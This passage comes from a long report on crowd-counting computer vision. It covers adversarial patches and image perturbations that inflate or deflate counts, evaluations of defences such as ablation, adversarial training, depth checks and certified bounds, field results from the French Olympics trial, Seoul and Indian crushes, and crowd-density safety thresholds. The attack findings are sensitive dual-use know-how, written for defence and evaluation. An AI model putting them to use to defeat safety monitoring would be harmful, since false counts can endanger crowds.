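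| Counter | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 68 | 75 | 312 | 247 |
| CAN | 62 | 74 | 386 | 347 |
| DA-Net | 72 | 90 | 147 | 141 |
| MCNN | 110 | 117 | 318 | 253 |
| CMTL | 101 | 115 | 313 | 276 |

The defence made every counter somewhat more accurate under attack and somewhat less accurate without one. The trade-off was poor for DA-Net, whose error rose by 18 people on clean images and fell by only six under attack.

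### Training on patches

The more common approach is adversarial training. The developer generates patches during training, pastes them into the images and teaches the model to count correctly despite them. Wu and colleagues tried this on MCNN and found it less effective than randomised ablation, with an error of 282 under attack.

Liu and colleagues then tested both defences against PAP, their stronger attack. They designed the white-box patches on the defended counters themselves, so the attacker could adapt to whatever the counters had learned. These are the errors with an 81×81 patch:

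| Counter | No defence | Adversarial training | Randomised ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCNN | 909 | 1,581 | 249 |
| CSRNet | 568 | 536 | 621 |
| CAN | 513 | 428 | 700 |
| BL | 1,091 | 1,076 | 328 |
| DM-Count | 751 | 258 | 387 |

Neither randomised ablation nor adversarial training works reliably. Randomised ablation greatly reduced the error of MCNN and BL but increased that of CSRNet and CAN. Adversarial training greatly improved DM-Count but made MCNN much worse. Even the lowest error in the table is about half the average crowd size.

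Randomised ablation often made counters more vulnerable to patches designed on other models. In 13 of the 20 pairings of different counters, the error was higher than without the defence. For example, without ablation, a patch designed on MCNN raised CSRNet's error only from 67 to 70, but with ablation the error was 149. The patches may have differed between the two tests, because Liu and colleagues probably designed those for the defended test on the retrained counters. The defended MCNN's error was between 247 and 259 whichever counter the patch was designed on, so an attacker gained nothing by knowing its parameters. Retraining may have made it sensitive to any unfamiliar object. Pasting an ordinary poster into the images would have tested this.

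Liu and colleagues also report that training on PAP patches makes a counter more accurate when nobody is attacking it, but their evidence comes from a different training procedure than the one they used to test robustness. For the accuracy tests, they generated all the patches once, from the original counter, and mixed the patched pictures with an equal number of clean ones. For the robustness tests, they kept generating new patches as the counter learned. The table compares the two procedures on DM-Count with no attack.

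| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Patches made once | Patches renewed during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part B, after training on Part A | 22.8 | 17.5 | 23.5 |
| Part A, after training on Part B | 142.4 | 129.8 | 140.0 |
| Objects that resemble a crowd | 42.3 | 38.4 | 40.4 |
| Bad weather | 239.2 | 228.9 | 242.2 |
| No people | 10.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |

Making the patches once gave better results in every comparison and took 34 hours instead of 622. Training on patches improved results by only 4% in bad weather, but the gain could be large on unfamiliar image collections. A DM-Count model trained on the Shanghai street scenes had an error of 1,094 on a set of extremely dense crowds, and training on patches cut this to 718. Some of the benefit may come from having more varied training pictures. On Part B, two standard ways of altering pictures, Cutout and Augmix, reduced the error to 18.0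 and 17.9, almost as low as the patches did.

Liu and colleagues report no new attack on the crowd-counting model after training it on fixed patches. The model may have learned to ignore those patches but still be vulnerable to a new one designed against the retrained version. Developers have good reason to try this training to improve accuracy, but it should not count as protection until someone has attacked the retrained model.

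### Checking the count against depth

A defence can also leave the count alone and warn the operator that somebody has tampered with the picture. Liu, Salzmann and Fua (2019), in *Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting*, train one network to produce both a density map and a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. The two maps come from the same internal features, so a change that disturbs the density will probably disturb the depth as well. The software compares the predicted depth with a reference and calculates

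|predicted depth − reference depth| / reference depth

for each pixel. If a wall is 10 m away and the network predicts 12 m, the result is 0.2. The software flags a pixel when this value exceeds 5% of the largest value found in training.

The depth reference can come from a depth sensor, the known geometry of the scene or a separate network that estimates depth. Wu and colleagues object that depth data are not generally available for crowd counting. A fixed camera is the easiest case because its view of the ground does not change, so the distances need measuring only once. In the largest test, however, the sensor data covered only 20 m, which is too short for a big square.

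Liu, Salzmann and Fua tested the depth check on pictures in which one quarter of the area had been digitally altered, with each colour value changed by at most 15 out of 255. They scored it by dividing the area correctly flagged by the area that was flagged, altered or both. A perfect score is 1, and flagging the whole picture every time would score 0.25. The best of the alternative methods scored 0.36 or less on the largest dataset, which averages 66 people per picture. The next table gives the depth check's results on that dataset, including those against an attacker who knows about the check and tries to keep the predicted depth unchanged.

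| Attack | Counting error (people) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | – |
| Attacker unaware of the check | 64.6 | 0.58 |
| Attacker puts little weight on hiding (0.01) | 63.8 | 0.45 |
| More weight (1) | 36.7 | 0.36 |
| Most weight (100) | 14.8 | 0.30 |

Liu, Salzmann and Fua conclude that an attacker who knows of the check cannot both mount an effective attack and avoid detection. The table supports a weaker claim, that the attack does less damage the more the attacker tries to hide. In the last row, the error is still more than three times the error on untouched pictures, and the detection score is close to that of a system that flags everything. The main text also does not give the false alarm rate for untouched pictures, which an operator would need to know before relying on the check.

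The method works less well without a sensor. With references from scene geometry, it scored between 0.36 and 0.49 in a set of outdoor scenes. Using a separate depth network on the largest dataset lowered the score against the unaware attacker from 0.58 to 0.50. Predicting depth did improve accuracy, though, reducing the clean counting error from 4.8 to 4.3.

This study did not include photographs of printed patches. A depth sensor would measure a poster's true distance whatever its pattern, so comparing that distance with the network's depth estimate could reveal the patch if the pattern also disturbed the estimate. But a patch optimised to raise the density estimate might not change the depth estimate, and if a second network supplied the reference depth, the same patch might cause the same error in both networks.

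### A guarantee for faint changes

Unlike the earlier randomised ablation study, *Bound Tightening Network for Robust Crowd Counting* (Wu, 2024) provides a bound that covers the count. Its method replaces each pixel value with the range of values that an attacker could give it, then calculates the range of possible results at every layer of the network. For example, if one step computes 2a − b, where a can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4, the result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The last layer gives a lower and an upper limit for every cell of the density map, and adding up the lower and upper limits separately gives the limits for the count.

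These limits are far too wide to be useful for an ordinary network, because the ranges grow from layer to layer. Wu therefore adds the width of the limits to the training objective and penalises large parameters, because they would widen the limits. The table gives the results for MCNN on Part A. Every row except the first gives a ceiling on the average error, which holds for any attacker who stays within the attack limit, including one who knows the defence.

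| Largest change to any colour value | Ordinary training | Training with bounds |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 110 | 121 |
| 1 step out of 255 | 2,968 | 157 |
| 3 steps | 20,883 | 236 |
| 5 steps | 49,628 | 327 |

Much of the 49,628 comes from slack in the calculation, so it does not show that an attack could add that many people. The ceilings after training are meaningful. The loss of accuracy on clean pictures is fairly small on Part A but proportionally much larger on Part B, the street scenes, where the error rose from 25 to 35.

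This guarantee does not cover patches, because it holds only if no pixel changes by more than a few steps, and a patch can change a pixel by up to 255. It does not fully cover CrowdGen either, whose stated limit is 8 steps. One could in principle let the pixels under a patch take any value and keep the rest fixed, then repeat the calculation for every possible patch position. Wu did not try this, and the resulting limits might again be too wide to use.

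### Finding and covering patches

Many defences for person detectors search the picture for a patch before counting the people. One such system, PAD, paints the suspected area black, and another, NAPGuard, draws a box around it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested both on patches designed to fool YOLOv2. In high-resolution street scenes, PAD often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and sometimes identified buildings behind pedestrians as patches. NAPGuard's average precision at finding patches was half what it was on a standard set of pedestrian photographs. The paper attributes these failures to small objects, so the defences may also fail with a camera above a square, where most people occupy few pixels. Both defences failed even though the patches were not designed to evade them.

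A defence can find a patch and the detector can still miss the person wearing it. If the software paints over most of a shirt, for example, too little of the body may remain visible for the detector to recognise. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 pictures. It concluded that a defence should be judged by how well the detector finds people once the defence has been applied, not by how accurately the defence locates patches. The comparison included physical tests and attacks adapted to the defences.

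Adversarial clothing is harder to defend against than a single patch. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) examined nine defences on two detectors and reported that one set of clothes defeated several of the defences in physical tests. Masking a pattern that covers the whole body leaves little of the person for the detector to find.

Certified defences for detectors do not need to recognise the patch. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) runs the detector on copies of the picture with different areas masked, then combines the resulting boxes, removing duplicates. If one copy hides the whole patch and still shows enough of the person, the detector finds the person in that copy, whatever the patch's pattern. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method, but it assumes a single patch. It also covers only objects that the detector can find in the masked copies,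 and these may be few. According to *ObjectSeeker*, the earlier *DetectorGuard* (2021) could guarantee detection for only about 30% of objects in one standard dataset and 10% in another, even when the patch covered just 1% of the picture and was far from the object.

These certificates cover hidden objects but not inflated totals. Pooling boxes from many copies makes it harder to hide a person, but it could also let through a false box that appears in only one copy, so an operator worried about overcounts would need a separate test. Certificates from image classification also cannot be applied directly to crowd counters. Liu and colleagues note that those methods depend on category labels and probabilities, which a density map does not have.

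Masking might still suit a density-map counter. Blacking out a patch designed to inflate the count would remove the phantom people from the total. It would also remove anybody standing behind the patch, but that would usually be a much smaller error. However, a dense crowd is also a busy texture, and a patch finder that mistook part of it for a patch would remove real people. None of these studies of detectors measured that effect on a crowd count.

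### Limits on what the counter may report

The simplest safeguard against an overcount is to reject impossible densities, though this would not prevent an undercount. In the earlier ten-by-ten grid, an overcount patch added 495 people by raising the count to 60 in each of nine cells. If the software capped every cell at ten, the patch could add at most 45. The cap would have to vary with distance from the camera, because more distant cells cover more ground, but a fixed camera makes that calculation possible. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested a cap.

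Operators can also limit how fast the count may rise. If the entrances admit at most five people a second, a count that rises by 400 in ten seconds must be wrong. This check could catch a patch as it comes into view, but not one that was already there when monitoring began. Smoothing the count has the same weakness and also delays genuine warnings. With a reading every ten seconds, the median of the last five responds to a sudden surge 20 seconds after the first high reading. Nobody has tested either method against a patch on a crowd counter. Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend looking for sudden identity switches and broken tracks, but they base this on the pattern of known attacks and give no test results.

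### Comparing independent counts

Running two different counters on the same picture takes little extra computation, and the transfer results for PAP suggest that comparing their totals could expose some attacks. A patch designed on DM-Count greatly raised BL's error but hardly affected SASNet's, so the totals from BL and SASNet would usually be far apart. Even a patch designed on five other counters at once raised SASNet's error only from 53 to 58. But an attacker who knew both models could optimise a pattern against both, and CrowdGen's whole-picture changes worked on SASNet too. Liu and colleagues did not test whether disagreement between counters works as an alarm.

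Overlapping cameras can also expose an attack, but with only two, the operator cannot tell which count is wrong when they differ. With three, the operator can take the median. If the counts for the same area are 480, 510 and 1,400, the median is 510, and one camera under attack cannot move the median outside the range of the other two counts. This method fails if the patch affects two of the cameras, which is more likely when all three run the same model. The cameras must also cover the same area, because counts from different parts of a square can differ without an attack.

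A different kind of sensor is less likely to share the camera's weakness. A turnstile registers each person mechanically, and lidar measures distances with laser pulses, so the colours of a printed pattern should have little effect on either. A thermal camera is a less certain safeguard, because some patches and clothing fool thermal detectors too. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the camera and the second sensor as a warning sign, but again did not measure how often it would give a warning. The depth check comes closest to a measured benefit, but it was tested with real depth sensors only against altered image files.

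The size of an attack that such a comparison can catch depends on the ordinary errors of the counters. Suppose a gate count is perfect and the operator raises an alarm when the camera differs from it by more than three times the camera's usual RMSE. For DM-Count, the figures that Liu and colleagues report would give these thresholds:

| | Clean RMSE | Alarm threshold | Average error, patch designed on CSRNet | Average error, patch designed on DM-Count |
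|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 93 | 280 | 249 | 751 |
| Part B | 12 | 35 | 27 | 296 |

An attacker with full knowledge of DM-Count would usually set off the alarm. The patch that transferred from CSRNet would often not trigger it, while still adding many people to the count. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms. Both parts of ShanghaiTech mix many scenes, so a counter adjusted to one fixed camera might have smaller errors and allow a lower threshold.

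Gate counts also have errors. If the gates miss 1% of 20,000 arrivals, the total is 200 too low, and the operator has to allow for that before suspecting the camera. Many squares have no gates. Where there are gates, they count how many people are inside but not where they are standing, so they cannot be used to detect a false count for one crowded corner unless somebody also counts the people moving in and out of it.

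## How deployed counting systems perform, and whether any has been attacked

Operators are unlikely to notice an attack on a counter if they don't know how often it is wrong in normal use. Some of the most detailed public evidence on normal performance comes from France, where police and transport operators tested automatic video analysis before, during and after the 2024 Olympics. A temporary law let the software search live video for eight kinds of event. *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*, a guide from the French data protection authority (CNIL), lists them as abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the flow, entry into a prohibited area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movement, excessive crowd density, and fire. Of these, detecting excessive density depends most directly on counting.

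### The French trial

The official evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation) assessed the trial in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images* (2025). Its members included parliamentarians, specialists in technology and data protection, and representatives of the services that used the software. They watched the software being used in control rooms, but the operators supplied the figures. The Paris police, the national railway (SNCF) and the Paris transport operator (RATP) used software from Wintics, and the town of Cannes used a product from Videtics.

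The table gives some of the results for the Wintics software. The SNCF's figures for prohibited areas cover six events before, during and after the Games.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Density | SNCF, Olympics | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Movement against the flow | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
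| Prohibited area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Prohibited area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, Olympics | 270 | 168 | 62% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The committee found the software broadly satisfactory for density, movement against the flow and prohibited areas. Results for abandoned objects were uneven, because the software often mistook benches, bins and cleaning equipment for luggage. It performed very poorly on fires and falls. It mistook car headlights and illuminated signs for flames, and in Cannes the other product once mistook the pavement for a person lying on it.

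An alert could be correct without being useful. If the software reported a maintenance worker on the tracks, the alert counted as correct because there was a person in the area it was set to monitor. RATP considered only one of its 305 correct density alerts relevant to its operations. At the Cannes film festival, the Videtics software raised 37,194 alarms of all kinds. Staff managed to process 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene.

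Density alerts were fairly rare, partly because operators often set a high threshold so that false alarms would not distract staff. An alert might require, for example, more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. The committee gives the high threshold as the reason the software detected no excessive density at the film festival.

The figures also measure alerts, not counts. Suppose an alarm should sound when more than 50 people stand in a zone of 10 square metres. If the software counts 55 people when 80 are there, the alert is correct although the count is 25 too low. If it counts 49 when 52 are there, it misses the event because of an error of three. A false alert rate of 10% therefore can't be converted into a mean absolute error or show whether the French software counts better or worse than the research models in earlier sections.

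### The crowds that nobody checked for

The share of false alerts also leaves out every crowd that the software missed. Engineers usually separate the two kinds of failure:

precision = correct alerts / all alerts,

recall = correct alerts / all events that should have caused an alert.

Of the Paris police's 401 density alerts, 359 were correct, a precision of 90%. Recall can't be calculated from the police figures because they don't include the number of dense crowds the software missed. It would be 90% if the software missed 40 and 26% if it missed 1,000.

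To measure recall, someone has to watch the same video and note what the software missed. The Comité d'évaluation asked several times for this check on a sample, but only some operators did it, and only occasionally. The police never did it on their own initiative. The committee also wanted staff to stage events in front of the cameras, such as abandoning a bag, to test whether the software would respond.

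Density software can also miss a crowd because its cameras don't cover the right area. After difficulties at the Gare de Lyon, a large Paris station, on 30 July 2024, SNCF checked whether its density software had missed anything. It concluded that none of the cameras set up to measure density could have detected overcrowding, given their fields of view. The software itself may have worked as intended that day.

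The trial's users unanimously praised the technology, but the French Sénat found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either keeping or abandoning it. That seems right for density in particular, because the trial provides decent evidence that most density alerts were correct but almost none about how many dangerous crowds would have gone unreported.

### What goes wrong without an attacker

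Dense crowds caused problems in the field as well as in the laboratory. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the software sometimes had difficulty counting people standing very close together, especially in the police tests, where the cameras were high up. It also did worse with cameras very close to the public, which did not capture whole bodies. The box-based model in the Hajj comparison failed in the same way, but AlYabis and colleagues tested general-purpose models on recorded video, not the system that Saudi authorities use during the pilgrimage.

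The operators at the Olympics had calibrated the software in good weather, and when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, they had to switch off the analysis on some cameras for a time. The Indian business newspaper Mint lists umbrellas, rain ponchos and reflections from wet pavements among the difficulties for software that detects heads. Umbrellas are probably worst for high cameras, because they may completely hide the people underneath. Liu and colleagues' results for DM-Count also suggest that bad weather makes counting much harder.

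Wintics' software could also work at night with infrared cameras, but the police found it much less effective then. Camera settings can matter too. In *A Study on the Pedestrian Detection Performance Evaluation Method*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues kept the software and camera the same while changing the camera's dynamic range, which determines how well it captures very bright and very dark areas together. Detection performance differed by up to 225%. The study measured pedestrian detection rather than crowd totals, but a counter that adds up detection boxes would be affected in the same way.

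A density estimate can be wrong even if the count is right, because it also depends on the area being counted. Suppose the software counts 80 people in an outlined zone of 20 square metres and correctly reports four per square metre. If a knock tilts the camera so that the same outline covers 30 square metres of an equally dense crowd, the software counts 120 people, still divides by 20 and reports six. The French committee mentions accidents, maintenance and malicious acts as reasons why a camera may move, and notes that the movement leads to many false alerts and missed events until somebody recalibrates the camera. Operators can mount cameras higher to protect them, but the greater distance and steeper angle make detection less accurate.

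Background objects can also look like people. At Vaires-sur-Marne, a rowing and canoeing venue east of Paris, moving branches, animals and insects set off intruder alerts. Density-map counters can make a similar mistake, as DM-Count did in pictures with nobody in them. Such errors are easy to overlook in a busy scene because they can offset missed people. If a counter misses 60 people in a crowd of 500 but mistakes leaves for 50 people, it reports 490, an error of only 2%. Once the leaves have fallen, it would report 440 for the same crowd.

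Some of the French cameras sent video over a mobile network that could not always carry enough frames per second for the software to work properly. Results were generally better in enclosed or partly enclosed places such as station corridors, perhaps because of where the cameras were placed.

Many of these failures depend on the site, so a product that works well in one place may do badly in another. Routine maintenance can also reduce them. Cannes got better results at its Christmas market than at the film festival, after staff and the supplier chose fixed cameras at a moderate height and adjusted the settings. The software did not learn during the trial, so the improvement came from the people who set it up. Part of the improvement came from raising the alert threshold, which reduces false alarms but can also make the software miss more.

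### What an accuracy claim leaves out

A claim such as "95% accurate" could mean that the software finds 95% of the people present, that 95% of its alerts are correct, or that its total is usually within 5% of the truth. If 100 people stand at a gate and the software finds 95 of them but also draws 20 boxes around shadows or people it has already counted, it has detected 95% of the people but reports a count of 115.

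The average may also come mostly from easy conditions. Suppose that a counter finds 99% of the people during each of nine quiet hours and 59% during one very crowded hour. Its average over the ten hours is

(9 × 99 + 59) / 10 = 95%.

The system misses two people in five during the only hour when the count matters for safety. An accuracy claim is therefore of little use unless it includes the crowd density, the method used to establish the true number, and the name of whoever did the comparison.

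*Crowd counting* (2026), a white paper from the camera manufacturer Hanwha Vision, says that the company's software detects heads because bodies are often hidden in a crowd. The company trained the model on images with varied viewing angles, lighting and hairstyles, and claims that it counts accurately even when bodies are partly hidden. Detecting heads is a sensible response to one problem in the French trial, where partly visible bodies reduced performance. But heads also hide one another in a dense crowd, and the company's description is not an independent test.

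South Korea's internet security agency certifies intelligent cameras that detect at least 90% of certain behaviours in a database of recorded video. The Asia Business Daily's *ADT Caps Obtains Certification for Intelligent CCTV Performance Testing* gives intrusion, loitering and arson as examples. A system that passes may still miscount a packed street, so certification for these behaviours is not a substitute for a test of crowd counting.

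### Seoul's cameras

Seoul has relied heavily on crowd-sensing cameras since October 2022, when a crush killed 159 people in an alley in the Itaewon nightlife area. The Korea Times' *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween safety measures* (2026) reports that 361 such cameras would monitor 14 districts over Halloween, alongside 3,271 officials, police officers, firefighters and stewards. The article gives no accuracy figure.

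The district that includes Itaewon inspected 218 cameras before the holiday to make sure they could communicate with the control centre, according to The Korea Times' *Yongsan to deploy 2,550 personnel in Itaewon* (2026). That kind of inspection can find a dead camera or a broken connection, but not software that miscounts the people in a clear picture.

Yongsan also has some protection against a single wrong number. Its congestion index combines camera data with subway arrivals and other city data, and staff look at the live pictures when the density crosses a threshold. Segye Ilbo's *핼러윈 안전관리 총력”…용산구, AI CCTV 218대 가동* adds that staff also use the cameras to check alerts from a separate interior ministry warning system. Staff would probably recognise a gross overcount from the live pictures. An undercount would be harder to catch, because without an alert from another source they might have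 no reason to look.

Public debate about the system has mostly concerned what it leaves out. In October 2023, JoongAng Ilbo's *좁은 길도 감지?"...핼러윈데이 코 앞, 인파관리 시스템 논란* reported a complaint by Lim Ho-seon, an opposition member of the National Assembly. He said that 24% of Seoul's roads were less than four metres wide, like the alley in Itaewon, and that the cameras could not properly assess such narrow, sloping places. The city answered that its system produced a reading within a second, and that adding map or phone data would slow it down. That does not address the complaint about slopes and widths. The article cites no comparison between the cameras' counts and the actual number of people on a street, which would be the most useful evidence here.

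### Puri, Bengaluru and Kolkata

Recent crowd disasters in India show a more basic problem: the counting system may not be running at all. In June 2025, a crush killed three people during a religious festival in Puri, for which officials had promoted an AI control centre. Hindustan Times' *Top cops were absent, AI surveillance failed* describes excerpts from the official inquiry, which found that only 123 of the 275 planned cameras had worked at any point and that the crowd-density software was missing altogether. Despite the headline, then, the failure was not a misjudgement of the crowd by software. The inquiry also blamed the absence of senior police officers and a decision to let a loaded truck into the crowd.

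After eleven people died in a crush outside Bengaluru's cricket stadium in 2025, the operators brought in a company called Staqu to count and monitor the crowds. Its chief executive, Atul Rai, told Hindustan Times that the software tracks density, bottlenecks and unusual movement, and warns the control room before overcrowding becomes critical. He considers the speed at which people enter and leave more important than a static headcount. This is the supplier's own description, and Rai gives no measured error in the interview. The official commission on the crush had found problems that no count could have solved, including gates that opened directly onto footpaths and a lack of holding areas. Only 79 of the 515 personnel assigned to the event were outside the gates.

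A crush in Kolkata on 17 October 2026 killed 19 people and injured about 25 at a pandal, a temporary pavilion for the Hindu festival of Durga Puja. Sharma, in *Rain, narrow exits, false alert*, reports the police's preliminary findings that a sudden downpour caused a surge in the crowd, the gates and approach road were narrow, and there were too few security staff. Police also suspect that an announcement that the structure was about to collapse caused panic. The investigations are continuing, and the Indian Express notes that investigators have yet to establish the exact sequence of events.

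It is unclear whether automated counting covered the pavilion. Mint reports that the Kolkata police use software to estimate crowd density from their cameras and raise alerts. After visiting the police control room, the chief minister wrote that live camera feeds were tracking footfall and crowd densities around major pavilions, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Kolkata Stampede* (2026), but he did not say whether software or police officers did the tracking. Mitra's *Chorbagan stampede* reports that police found nearly half of the cameras were not working at the time, including one near the exit gate.

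A retired judge leads one of the two inquiries and has three months to report. Published accounts of its work up to the end of October mention exits, lighting, crowd control, possible structural defects and the conduct of police and organisers, but not automated counting. It may still come up, since the evidence will include camera footage and the police control room's logbook, according to National Herald's *Kolkata stampede*. These might show whether anyone received a density alert and when. None of these reports attributes the crush to a wrong count or suggests an attack on a camera system. A perfect counter could have warned of a dense crowd before the rain, but it could not have predicted the announcement.

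### Whether anyone has attacked a deployed counter

None of these evaluations, inquiries and news reports describes a confirmed case of someone using a pattern in the scene to change a deployed system's count. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because operators would often be unable to recognise an attack.

In the French trial, an overcount attack would have looked like any other false alert. The software showed staff the type of event it had detected but did not mark the part of the picture that had triggered the alert. If a printed pattern had set off a density alarm in a half-empty hall, the operator would have seen that the hall was not crowded, recorded a false alert and moved on. RATP would have liked the software to mark the cause, while SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without being influenced. Marking would be especially useful against attacks,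 because staff would notice if a crowd alarm highlighted a poster.

A long-lasting attack might stand out more. RATP required at least 30 seconds between alerts from the same camera about the same event in the same zone, so a poster left in place could cause up to 120 alerts an hour. Staff would surely notice that, but they might blame a bad setting or a reflection. An undercount attack would leave even less of a trace, because it would cause missed events, which operators hardly ever looked for.

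The lack of reports is strong evidence that few attacks have happened only if attacks are likely to become public. Suppose ten attacks have taken place, each with an independent 5% chance that somebody recognised and reported it. The chance of no reports would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the chance of a report were 50% per attack, the chance of no reports would be about one in a thousand. For counters that nobody audits, 5% seems closer to the truth.

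Incident databases have the same limitation if they depend on press reports. OECD's *France to Generalize AI-Powered Surveillance Post-2024 Olympics* (2024), an entry in an AI incident monitor, classifies the French system as a hazard because a news article described possible harm to privacy and human rights but no incident. If an operator mistook an attack for a software error, there would be no article to classify.

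Reports of hacked cameras would not settle the question either, because an intruder with network access can replace the live picture with an old recording or change the count directly, without needing a pattern. The French operators guarded against this kind of attack by encrypting video sent over public networks, keeping the analysis servers separate from other systems and restricting access to authorised staff. SNCF also commissioned a security audit, which identified several things to correct. None of these measures would stop a printed pattern, because the camera would send a genuine picture of it through the encrypted connection. Moving or covering a camera is a third kind of interference. Like a printed pattern, it acts before the video enters the network, but it works by spoiling the view and needs no knowledge of the counting model.

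The published attacks may also work poorly against deployed products. Hanwha Vision's software detects individual heads, so a patch designed to raise the estimated crowd density in a small area might have no effect, or might cause the software to detect a few heads that aren't there. Patterned clothing may not work either, because it leaves the wearer's head uncovered.

To confirm an attack, an investigator would need the stored video, the counts the software reported at the time, and a manual count of the same frames. The investigator could then mask the suspicious object and run the software again. If the count returned to normal, the object caused the error. The investigator would also have to compare the object's effect with that of ordinary posters to find out whether somebody had designed it to cause the error. If the operator has deleted the video or kept only the alerts, none of these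 tests is possible.

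## What a false count does to crowd safety, policing and protest

A false count does harm only if a person or an automatic system acts on it. In a typical safety system, the software estimates how many people are in a marked zone and divides by the zone's area. If the resulting density exceeds a threshold, the software alerts a control room, where an operator decides what to do.

### From the count to the decision

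Seoul's crowd-sensing cameras send an alert at five to six people per square metre, the highest of the city's levels according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Never again* (2026). The Korea Times reports that the alert goes to the city, the police and the fire service at the same time. Two Seoul districts have published their own levels. Smart City Korea (2022) summarises a manual from Mapo, which includes the Hongdae nightlife area, and The Asia Business Daily describes electronic street signs in Seocho.

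| People per m² | Mapo | Seocho |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | – | Green sign |
| 2 to 3 | Closer camera monitoring | – |
| 3 to 4 | – | Yellow sign |
| 4 to 5 | Standby team called out, police and fire service informed | – |
| 5 or more | – | Red sign, loudspeaker announcements |
| 6 to 7 | Text alert to the public, staff and emergency services sent to the scene | – |

The same error can therefore have different consequences in different places. If the true density is 6 and the software counts 15% too few people, it reports 5.1. Seocho's sign would still be red, but Mapo would not yet send anyone to the scene.

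Seocho's signs also appear to change without an operator's approval, so a false count would reach pedestrians directly. *LiDAR for Crowd Management* (2026), a survey of crowd monitoring with laser sensors, describes systems that could move barriers or redirect people automatically.

The strongest measures usually limit how many people can arrive. The Asia Business Daily's *Yongsan District Implements Four-Stage Crowd Management for a Safe Halloween in Itaewon* reports that the options at the highest of four levels include running trains through the station without stopping. On Halloween night in 2026, trains skipped the station from 11.47 pm, and the authorities restricted traffic on the main road from 6 pm. A year earlier, they did not restrict traffic until 10.40 pm, after assessing the crowd, according to The Straits Times' *Costumes, drug scare and tributes to victims mark Halloween weekend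 in Seoul* (2026). A false live count has less influence on a closure that officials plan in advance.

### Why density and flow matter more than the total

At 9 pm that night, Hongdae held an estimated 120,000 to 125,000 people and Itaewon 30,000 to 32,000. Police reported no major incident in either place. These totals are a poor measure of the danger, because 30,000 people can be safe spread across a whole district while a few hundred are in danger in one alley. *Detecting self-organising patterns in crowd motion* (2024) identifies density, not crowd size, as the critical factor.

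In a dense enough crowd, people can no longer choose where they move. Fruin (1993), in *The causes and prevention of crowd disasters*, puts this threshold at about seven people per square metre. At that density, shock waves can lift people off their feet and carry them three metres or more. He attributes almost all crowd deaths to compressive asphyxia, in which pressure on the body stops a person breathing, rather than trampling.

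Collective movement can begin at lower densities. In *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) studied the crowd at the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, which gathers gradually in the hour before the opening ceremony. According to Physics Today, the crowd began to sway in roughly circular orbits above about four people per square metre. Hundreds of people moved together this way without anyone directing them, according to the review *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025).

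No single threshold suits every crowd. A study of the 2016 Kumbh Mela festival, led by Ashish Verma, a civil engineer at the Indian Institute of Science, recommended a limit of six to seven people per square metre, according to Hindustan Times' *How crowds turn deadly*. By Fruin's account, that leaves little or no margin. The German fire-protection association vfdb notes that traffic law allows eight standing passengers per square metre on buses, but sees no scientific justification for treating that density as safe. Body size also matters. In *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters*, Helbing, Johansson and Al-Abideen had to multiply the densities they measured among pilgrims near Mecca by 0.7 to match a standard curve relating density to walking speed.

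Helbing and colleagues analysed video of the crowd at Mina on 12 January 2006, shortly before and during a crush that, according to Hindustan Times, killed 362 people. They calculated local density by placing a Gaussian over each person and summing the values, much as a density map does, but in metres on the ground instead of pixels. They found that, as a rule of thumb, the highest local density was twice the average.

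An average over a zone can therefore hide a dangerous spot even when the count is exact. Suppose that 160 people stand in one corner of 20 square metres and another 160 in the remaining 80. The corner has eight people per square metre, but the average for the whole zone is 3.2, so an alarm set at four would not sound. Smaller zones would reveal the crowded corner, but the same counting error changes their density more. In a zone of ten square metres with 30 people in it, ten phantom people are enough to set off an alarm set at 40.

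The area also has to be the space people can use. Monika Vij, a geographer who maps pressure points at Indian pilgrimage sites, told Hindustan Times in *A fine balance* that planners often get the width of a lane wrong because they ignore parked vehicles, stalls and temporary structures. If 300 people are in a 100-square-metre zone and these obstacles occupy half of it, the software reports three people per square metre when the real density is six.

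Flow, the number of people who pass each second, shows whether density is about to rise. When local density at Mina exceeded six people per square metre, local flow fell to a third or less, so people arrived faster than they could leave. Stop-and-go waves began when outflow dropped below 0.8 people per second for each metre of width.

Suppose that five people a second enter a 100-square-metre zone and the only way out is four metres wide. At 0.8 people per metre per second, 3.2 people leave each second, so the zone gains 1.8. If it starts with 300 people, it reaches 400 in under a minute and 700 in less than four minutes. Predicting this rise requires the difference between the entry and exit rates, not just the total of 300.

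Density and flow still do not fully describe the danger. In a dense crowd, what Helbing and colleagues call "crowd turbulence" throws people in random directions. They propose measuring the risk by

pressure = density × variance of the speeds,

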